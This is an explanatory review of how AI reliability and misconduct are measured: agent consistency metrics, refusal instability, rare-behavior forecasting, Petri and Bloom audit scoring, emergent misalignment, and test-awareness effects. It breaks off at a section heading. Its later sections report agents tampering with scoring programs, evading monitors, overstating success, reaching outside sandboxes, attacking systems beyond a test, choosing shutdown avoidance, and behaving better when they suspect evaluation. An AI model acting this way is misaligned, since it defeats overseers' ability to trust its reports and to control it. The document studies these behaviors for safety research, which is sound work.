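An auditor with more than four runs per task can estimate all-of-4 success as the share of possible sets of four runs that contain no failure. If a model succeeded in five of six runs, that share is 5 of 15, or 0.33. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives 0.48. This second method overestimates on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

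### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat reliability as separate from the success rate. They drew four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics for them.

| Aspect | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
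| Robustness | Whether the success rate holds up when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a Brier score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

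They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other was the set of 26 τ-bench airline tasks in which Cuadron and colleagues had found no errors. Each model attempted each task five times. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed this, so most of the remaining variation came from factors such as rounding in parallel calculations and the load on the provider's servers.

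Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. It is 0 for model G, whose *p* is 0.5 on every task, and 1 for model H, whose *p* is always 1 or 0. With only five runs per task, G's expected score would be 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and sometimes come out four to one by chance.

H gets a perfect score even though it fails most of its tasks, because this metric counts consistent failure as consistency. If a model improves from 10% to 90% success on every task, its outcome consistency is 0.64 both before and after, but its all-of-5 success rises from practically zero to 59%. Outcome consistency can therefore stay flat even when a model gets many more tasks right every time.

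Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the 24 months of releases. Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. This average rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency remained low. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because large models have more ways to approach a task.

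Part of the overall score, robustness to tool failures and changes in data format, had little room to rise because most models already kept nearly all of their success rate under these conditions. Outcome consistency had room to improve, so its slow progress is better evidence that reliability is lagging, though it gives no credit for turning consistent failures into consistent successes.

A user can't tell which answers to check from good calibration alone. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are the same for successes and failures. Discrimination is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success.

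Errors in the answer key affect these metrics differently. When Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 sound ones, predictability was better on the sound tasks for almost every agent, while consistency did not reliably change. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong, but it still looks consistent if it gives that answer in all five runs, because every run is scored as a failure.

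### Why safety stayed out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score as

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations,

where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation, such as exposing a customer's data, in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. If safety were one of four equal parts of the overall score, these violations would lower the total by only 0.0025, and a gain of one point in consistency would cancel them out. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat any decline as a breach of a hard limit.

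But the safety score is itself an average. Low-severity violations in 4% of tasks also give a score of 0.99, so a company still has to look at frequency and severity separately. The most common violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A language model judged the violations, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it makes errors.

Rabanser and colleagues also describe their choice of metrics and how they combine them as "subjective design choices". Suppose one agent scores 0.50 for consistency and 0.90 for both robustness and predictability, while another scores 0.75 on all three. With equal weights, the first wins by 0.77 to 0.75. If consistency counts for half of the total, the second wins by 0.75 to 0.70. They suggest leaving out the metrics for repeated actions when the work is creative, since variety may be welcome. They recommend looking at the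 individual metrics that matter for a given use.

The setup also limits the results. Each benchmark used one scaffold, and others might give quite different reliability profiles. A temperature of zero may also make agents look more reliable than they would be in a product that uses a higher temperature to get better answers.

### Easy questions that a model must answer correctly sixteen times

Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong, so we should expect some variation between runs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their benchmark, published by Google, has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam'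 Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly in all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try. When they had four tries and needed only one success, they reached 100%. When every answer in a family had to be right, they passed 85.8% of families on average, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

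If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would pass only 61% of families. The best models did much better, so their mistakes must be concentrated in relatively few families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of single answers wrong and failed 7.6% of families, so it must have answered wrongly nearly 30% of the time in the families it failed. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, and that extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

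A family score combines variation between runs with variation between questions. A model that always solves three of a family's four variants and never solves the fourth is consistent from run to run but fails the family. An auditor who wants to know whether rerunning a failed question would help has to score each question separately.

The top scores spread out when every answer had to be right, but Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, gives the same order for the first three models as on a single try. Their single-try scores were 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 96.8% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The best five models cover a range of about 2 points on the single-try statistic and 12 on the stricter one. But the stricter statistic has a wider margin of error, because it depends on 136 families instead of 544 questions. Astra's stricter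 score of 92.4% has a margin of about 4.5 points either way, so small differences between neighboring models may be due to chance.

The 85.8% probably understates how reliably the best models answer easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five older models had failed it at least once in four tries. Two of those older models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this selection may have favored OpenAI's models, which took the first two places.

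The result also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt, and that figure already excludes questions that more than one of the four raters got wrong. The comparable single-attempt rate for the best models is 96% to 98%.

### Refusals that change from one run to the next

A model may also refuse a harmful request in one run and answer it in the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label.

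That range combines random variation with the effect of changing the temperature. At a fixed temperature, the share of requests with more than one label ran from 9.5% at temperature 0 to 19.6% at temperature 1.0. These lower figures also come from five responses per request instead of 20, which leaves fewer chances to see a change. If a model refuses a request with probability *p* and otherwise complies, the chance of seeing both results in *K* runs is

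1 − *p*^*K* − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, the chance that at least one run gets a different label from the others is 23% with five runs and 64% with 20. The share of requests with changing labels therefore can't be compared between studies that used different numbers of runs.

Some of the label changes are between a refusal and a partial answer, and some may come from the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, labels changed for 32% of requests when a larger Llama model judged the responses, and for 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku did. The least stable requests were mostly about copyrighted text, which also caused most of the disagreement between Zhang's judge instructions.

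Larsen also calculates a stability score, the share of the 20 responses to a request that have the most common label. Gemma 3 12B had the highest average stability but the lowest refusal rate, at 78.5%. Qwen3 8B refused 92.5% of the time but was less stable. As with outcome consistency, a model that reliably does the wrong thing gets a perfect score.

A single response had the same label as the majority of all 20 responses in 92.4% of cases, and the majority of three responses did in 95%. Larsen recommends at least three responses per request, which is reasonable for finding out how a model usually responds to a particular request. But a majority vote is the wrong summary when an attacker can try again. One response per request may be enough to estimate the average refusal rate over 876 requests, because chance changes in opposite directions largely cancel out.

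### Forecasting behavior too rare to appear in a test

A behavior that occurs once in ten million uses will not appear in any practical number of test runs, but a widely used model may handle billions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such behavior from tests in which it never appears. Their method extrapolates to a larger number of different queries, whereas Feng and colleagues extrapolated to more attempts at the same requests.

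For each test query, Jones and colleagues first estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response will show the behavior. They can do this by sampling many responses. For a specific forbidden output, they can also calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each token, so they can detect a chance of one in a billion without drawing a billion samples. Two queries that both led to refusals may have very different elicitation probabilities.

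Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how high the highest one will be among *n* queries. It converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with record floods and other extremes, suggests that for the highest scores

ln(1/*n*) = *a* × score + *b*,

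where 1/*n* is the share of queries with at least that score. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. The tenth highest out of 1,000 represents what the auditor would expect as the highest out of 100. Written as powers of ten, the two probabilities have exponents of −4 and −6, so the exponent shrank by a third as the number of queries grew tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by a third each time, a line through these two points gives:

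| Number of queries | Expected highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The test itself would almost certainly contain no harmful response, but the forecast is that a million queries would include one that elicits a harmful response about once in every 15 tries.

The chance of at least one incident is a different estimand and can be high even if no single query is very risky. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an incident, it is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this chance too, by simulating a large set of queries from the test results and the fitted line.

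The main test of the method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The method used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 later ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. With 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, 86% of the forecasts of misuse were that close. The average error over all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

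Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous, because they could reassure a developer about an unsafe model. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

Most of these tests predicted the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each one for a keyword. In three of four cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

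They also used the method to forecast misaligned choices. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the model favor the misaligned option, the average error was 14 points. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it would do as an agent.

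The forecasts assume that later queries will resemble the test queries. Users find new applications, and attackers change their approach when one fails, so the riskiest real queries may be of a kind the test did not include. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, from ten points that would be different in another test. If a judge labels sampled responses, its false alarms add to the problem, because queries whose harmless answers it tends to misread are likely to be among the top ten.

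### Supervised drafting and unattended payments

Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but should not work alone.

Any-of-*K* success is a suitable measure for someone who asks for several drafts and can recognize a good one. Four drafts from model G would include a good one for 94% of tasks, compared with 40% for H. Picking one of G's drafts at random would succeed only 50% of the time, so the gain depends as much on the person's ability to choose as on the extra drafts. For someone who asks for a single draft, the average success rate is the right measure, and good discrimination would help them decide how carefully to check the draft.

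Software is not always a good substitute for that person. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 checked plans and accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones and rejected 1 of 55 valid ones. If a checker with these error rates picked the first of G's drafts that it accepted, only about 54% of its picks would be good. The paper recommends choosing the measure of reliability according to the model's role in the system, the form of its output and the property in question.

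If an agent makes payments without supervision, the company needs to know which kinds of payment succeed every time. If the ten tasks are ten kinds of payment, the company can give H the four that worked in every run and have a person do the rest. It can't leave any of them to G, although G has the higher average. But the company would need many more than four runs of each kind to rely on this, because a kind of payment that fails 5% of the time still succeeds in all four runs about 81% of the time.

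The average still determines how many mistakes the company should expect. With 1,000 payments a month and a 99.9% average success rate, it should expect one wrong payment a month, regardless of how the failures are spread. If every payment carries the same independent risk, there is a 37% chance that a month will pass without an error. If the same payment fails every month, no month is free of errors, but the company can identify that payment and handle it itself. The average may be enough for a company that can easily reverse a wrong payment. Otherwise, the company needs all-of-*K* success, a separate limit on severe violations, and, if it makes millions of payments, a forecast of failures too rare to have appeared in its tests.

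## Graded misconduct scores in alignment audits

A model that flatters a user and a model that secretly sabotages the user's code are both dishonest, but the second is much more so. To capture such differences in severity, many alignment audits have a judge grade each transcript on a scale instead of giving it a yes or no. The auditor must then summarize several hundred grades in one figure, such as the average or the share at or above a cutoff.

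Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is a widely used tool for alignment audits. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. One language model, the auditor, uses it to invent a user, write the target model's system prompt, simulate the results of any tools, and hold a long conversation with the target. A judge model then grades the transcript. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 qualities, such as sycophancy, that the judge can grade from 1 to 10. A higher grade is worse for most of them, but better for a few, such as "admirable".

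For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions and published average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for overall misaligned behavior, about 0.15, just ahead of GPT-5, and the worst models scored about 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average for deception toward the user, about 0.07. An average of 0.07 could mean flagrant lies in 7% of transcripts or a little evasiveness in all of them. Anthropic called such metrics "inherently reductive" and recommended reading the transcripts as well.

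Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger test with 181 seed instructions. Two auditor models ran each one, and three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) graded every transcript, which gave 1,086 grades per model for each quality. Anthropic warns that the averages are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because their absolute size depends on how many seed instructions give a model the opportunity to misbehave. If only 10 of the 181 gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, a model that did so every time would average about 0.055. Adding seeds that elicit no misbehavior from any model lowers all the averages in proportion and preserves the ranking, but adding seeds that elicit more misbehavior from some models than from others can change the ranking.

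Bloom, a companion tool, measures one chosen behavior in depth. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it to test 16 models for four behaviors, including sabotage and self-preservation, with three sets of 100 transcripts for each model and behavior. Their headline figure is the elicitation rate, a threshold rate that gives the share of transcripts graded 7 or higher. Bloom can also report the average grade.

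An auditor who runs each scenario several times can report the worst score too. According to Meridian Labs' *Evaluation*, the current version of Bloom averages repeated runs by default, but the auditor can choose the median, the most common grade or the highest grade instead. If five runs of a scenario get grades of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 9, the average is 2.8, and the median and most common grade are both 1. With a cutoff of 7, the scenario counts as misconduct only if the auditor uses the highest grade. Like any-of-*K* success, the highest grade can never fall as the auditor adds runs. The choice matters most for scenarios with middling averages, where Gupta and colleagues found the largest differences between runs.

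### When averages and threshold rates disagree

Suppose a judge grades 100 transcripts from each of two models. Model A gets 95 grades of 1 and five grades of 10. Model B gets a 4 on every transcript.

| Summary statistic | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 1.45 | 4 |
| Share graded 4 or higher | 5% | 100% |
| Share graded 7 or higher | 5% | 0% |
| Worst grade | 10 | 4 |

B is worse on the first two lines and A on the last two. The grades are ordinal, so they rank transcripts without measuring the distance between them. Averaging them treats the step from 1 to 4 as being as bad as the step from 7 to 10, which a judge's instructions rarely justify. If each extra grade stood for twice as much harm, a 1 would count as 1 unit, a 4 as 8 and a 10 as 512, and A would average about 26.6 units and B 8.

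Some pairs of models stay in the same order however the auditor values the grades. Let *G*(*c*) be the share of a model's transcripts with grade *c* or higher, and let *u*(*c*) be the value the auditor gives to grade *c*, with higher grades always getting higher values. Every transcript counts for at least *u*(1). Those with a grade of 2 or more add *u*(2) − *u*(1), those with 3 or more also add *u*(3) − *u*(2), and so on. The average value is therefore

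*u*(1) + [*u*(2) − *u*(1)] × *G*(2) + … + [*u*(10) − *u*(9)] × *G*(10).

With the ordinary grades, every bracket equals 1, and the formula gives 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 for A and 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 for B. The brackets are still positive with any other increasing values, so if one model's share is at least as large as the other's at every cutoff, its average is also at least as large. Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance.

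If the two curves cross, the auditor can make either average the higher one by putting nearly all of the increase in *u* at a cutoff where that curve's share is larger. The curves for A and B cross between 4 and 5. A threshold rate is the extreme case, in which *u* jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoff and is flat everywhere else. An auditor can check for crossings by publishing the share at or above every grade, which takes only nine numbers on a 10-point scale.

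Bond and Lang (2019) made this problem well known in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. Surveys ask people whether they are, for instance, very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and researchers compare group averages. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that none met the conditions for a ranking that holds under every rescaling. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) replied, in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, that reversing such results often requires assuming that people use the scale very unevenly.

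That defense is weaker for misconduct. For A to have the higher average, the step from 1 to 10 must be more than 20 times as bad as the step from 1 to 4. This would be a strange assumption about happiness, but a company might well consider one act of sabotage more than 20 times as bad as one evasive answer. Bond and Lang's work also points to a limit of dominance. A ranking based on dominance holds for any values that increase with the grade, but it can still be wrong if cases within a grade differ. Two people who both answer "very happy" may not be equally happy, and two transcripts with a 10 may not be equally harmful.

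Sampling error affects the two statistics differently. The difference of 2.55 in average grade is about 13 standard errors. The difference of five transcripts to none at the cutoff of 7 is weaker evidence, since an exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.06. A's true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and B's could be as high as 3%. Any apparent crossing at the top of the scale is also weak evidence, because it may depend on one or two transcripts. The uncertainty is larger when the scenarios resemble each other. For example, Bloom can produce 50 scenarios by writing ten and varying each one, which gives less information than 50 unrelated scenarios.

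### How well the judges grade

Gupta and colleagues graded 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviors, and compared their grades with those from 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the hand grades most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. These two had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying their mistakes.

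Spearman's correlation compares only the order of the transcripts, so it is a poor check on a threshold rate. A judge that graded every transcript one point too high would have a correlation close to 1, but it would count every transcript that deserved a 6 as misconduct. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the grades into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 and the human graders agreed most often in the low and high groups. This makes the elicitation rate more reliable for a model like A, whose grades are all extreme. For a model whose transcripts mostly fall just below the cutoff, a small change in the judge's strictness could change the rate a lot.

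Judges also graded the same transcripts five times. The Claude models' grades rarely changed, while GPT-5's often did. Petri 2.0 averages the grades of three judges, which reduces the influence of any one of them. However, grades of 1, 1 and 10 then produce the same score as three 4s, although the first set suggests that two judges missed something or that the third raised a false alarm.

To check the whole procedure, Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to show ten unusual behaviors, such as flattering the user, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom gave the instructed model clearly higher scores for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model showed about as often as the instructed one.

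Bloom also reproduced a ranking that Anthropic had made with a different statistic. In its system card for Sonnet 4.5, a published report on the model's tests, Anthropic measured how much more often a model picks an option when told that the option is its own. Bloom measured the share of transcripts in which the model favored itself. Both statistics ranked four Claude models in the same order, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased.

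The ranking of the four models was less stable when Gupta and colleagues changed Bloom's settings. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). *W* was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied conversation length, but only 0.38 when they varied how much the auditor model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate under nearly every setting, while the other three changed places. With only four models, *W* is a rough measure.

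The choice of auditor model can matter even more. One of the ten odd behaviors was becoming increasingly cheerful during a conversation. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the average grades of the instructed and ordinary models differed by about one point, compared with about six points for other auditors. A low misconduct score can therefore mean that the auditor was bad at eliciting the behavior.

### Emergent misalignment and its cutoffs

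One of the most discussed findings in alignment research rests on a threshold rate. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user was not told about. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers praised dictators, recommended dangerous acts or called for humans to be subject to AI. The effect practically disappeared when they trained another copy on the same flawed code but had the users request it for a security class.

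GPT-4o also served as the judge, giving every answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment and one for coherence. Betley and colleagues discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time and the original model almost never did. On a larger set of preregistered questions, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

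The coherence cutoff changes the denominator of the misalignment rate. If 40 of a model's 100 answers are incoherent and 12 of the remaining 60 are misaligned, the rate is 20%, but it would be 12% if the denominator included all 100 answers. The filter is sensible because garbled text is weak evidence of a model's values, but it gives two models with different amounts of garbled text different denominators.

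An average would have made the finding look much milder. If a model scores 90 on alignment in 80% of its answers and 10 in the other 20%, its average is 74, which could also result from a slight decline in every answer. The threshold rate, the share of answers that score below a set cutoff, better describes a model that usually behaves normally but sometimes gives a badly misaligned answer.

Betley and colleagues chose the two cutoffs after reading dozens of graded answers. They also tried other cutoffs and report that the comparisons between groups of models stayed the same, so the direction of the effect does not depend on the cutoff of 30. One would expect this if the retrained model has more bad answers than the original at every cutoff, which would be dominance in the sense above.

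The rate is much less stable than the direction of the effect. In Betley and colleagues' own tests, it rose when the model had to answer in a template that looked like code. A model they trained on number sequences with sinister associations gave misaligned answers only when the question had a similar format to the training data. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) repeated the insecure-code training on nine open models and found a misalignment rate of 0.68%, compared with 0.07% before training. The rate was 0.96% when answers had to be in JSON and 0.42% when they were in ordinary prose. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) trained models on bad medical advice and similar text, and reached rates of up to 40% with 99% of answers coherent.

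These replications do not show how much of each rate comes from the judge, because Turner and colleagues largely kept the original grading method. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used its own questions and grading instructions and also found the effect. It also changed the training data, so its results support the existence of the effect more than any particular rate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since added an experiment on emergent misalignment to its regular tests of new models.

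### Misconduct rates in late 2026

Current trackers and system cards mostly report the share of runs that contain misconduct. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's headline figure for cheating is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, for example, was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using.

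GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Because each of the 25 scenarios makes up 4% of the average, Neon could have reached 8.0% by cheating in every run of two scenarios and never in the others, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. In the first case, treating the scenarios as a sample from a wider population would give Neon's rate a standard error of about 5.5 points, and the gap between Neon and Astra would be only 1.3 standard errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios, so its high rate doesn't depend on one or two that Gray Swan happened to choose.

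Published cheating rates can differ widely because of what researchers count and how they search for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. An earlier NIST review found cheating in 0.3% of its records from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The two rates have different denominators, successful runs and all records. Kouremetis's models passed 41.5% of the time on average, and 26.1% without cheating, so about 15.4% of all runs succeeded by cheating. That is still about 50 times NIST's figure. The remaining gap could come from the models, the tasks or the search method. People confirmed every successful case of cheating that NIST reported, but NIST warned that its tool could have missed others, so 0.3% is closer to a minimum than an estimate.

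These tests put agents in situations where cheating is possible and useful. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, instead looked at 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of evading a monitor, and about 2% contained a severe case of overstating success, such as deleting a test and then reporting that all tests had been converted. "Severe" is again a cutoff on a graded scale of misconduct, and a lower cutoff would have given higher rates.

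System cards compare a new model with its predecessors, so readers tend to use them for claims about trends. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

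The drop from 39% is far too large to be due to chance in any test of reasonable size, but an auditor would need about 60,000 independent scenarios per model to establish the difference between 3.1% and 3.3%. The rates also don't show whether the remaining 3.1% are as serious as the earlier cases. If only the minor violations disappeared, the average severity of the rest would be higher.

A different problem arises when readers combine several tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But on two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Although an average over all the tests would show little change, a user who relies on an agent's closing report would notice the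 decline, unless the agent has the extra instructions that OpenAI added to its coding product to reduce these omissions.

A new model can also be worse than its predecessors on one kind of misconduct. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used Petri to simulate cybersecurity tests with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. GPT-6 Astra attacked systems outside the test more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The older models' lower rates may partly mean that the auditor didn't find the setups most likely to make them fail, a limitation Anthropic notes about its own audits.

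### Models that suspect a test

All of these rates become harder to interpret when a model notices that it is in a test and behaves better as a result. If a model suspects a test in a share *w* of transcripts, then

measured rate = *w* × rate when suspicious + (1 − *w*) × rate when not suspicious.

Suppose two models never misbehave when they suspect they are being tested. The first suspects a test in 90% of transcripts and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, so its measured rate is 1%. The second suspects a test in 10% of transcripts and misbehaves in 5% of the rest, so its measured rate is 4.5%. The first looks safer, but in real use, where neither has reason to be suspicious, it would misbehave twice as often. This can happen even if the first model has the lower rate at every cutoff on the grading scale, because the grades measure only conduct in the test.

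Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test by the British institute in which a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That leaves very few transcripts of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and in some of those it may have suspected one without saying so.

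For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to make the tests more realistic by rewriting the seed instructions and adding a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, the two changes reduced voiced suspicion in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. Rates of misaligned behavior stayed broadly similar for most models. Unprompted drastic action became less frequent in several of them. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic found that this was likely because the new tests hid the opportunities for misconduct among ordinary material and some models overlooked them, in which case the lower scores are not evidence of better conduct.

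Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program later gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. In side-by-side comparisons with real transcripts, the audit transcript passed as the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which models cheated did not change significantly. Dish, an add-on for Petri's third version, also aims to make audits more realistic by running them inside the software that customers use.

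So far, more realism has not revealed a large amount of hidden misconduct. However, the audits were still usually judged less realistic in the comparison, and a model that can tell the difference may still be adjusting its behavior. Gupta and colleagues instead removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 transcripts that the judge graded 7 or higher for awareness of the test, lack of realism or an invalid setup. The measured rate of self-favoring answers rose slightly. Such filtering takes little effort, but it can't establish that suspicion caused the good behavior, because an unconvincing scenario may both arouse suspicion and give the model less reason to misbehave.

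## Political and hiring bias measured in different ways

Alignment audits grade what a model writes in a conversation, but many tests of political bias give the model a questionnaire and record only which options it picks. A popular questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each proposition has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.

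### Forced choices and free answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that 10 of 12 earlier papers using the Political Compass Test had forced models to choose an option. When they gave ten models the propositions and options without forcing a choice, even the model with the highest rate of valid answers chose an option only 75.8% of the time, and four models never did. Of 100 sampled invalid answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice therefore records a political position where the model would otherwise have given none.

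They then compared forced multiple-choice answers with free text from two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. The free-text prompts required a clear stance, for instance in a blog post, and GPT-4 labeled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral 7B, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text, while no proposition changed from disagreement to agreement.

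This one-sided pattern suggests that the models were simply more likely to disagree in free text. Disagreeing with a left-wing proposition moves a model's score to the right, and disagreeing with an authoritarian one makes the model look more libertarian. The apparent political shift therefore depends on how the test words its propositions. About two-thirds of the changes on the economic scale were to the right.

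Small changes to the multiple-choice prompt also affected the results. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion rather than how it "perceives" a proposition shifted its position by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings, so their general direction was more stable than their exact position.

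### Reading only the first token

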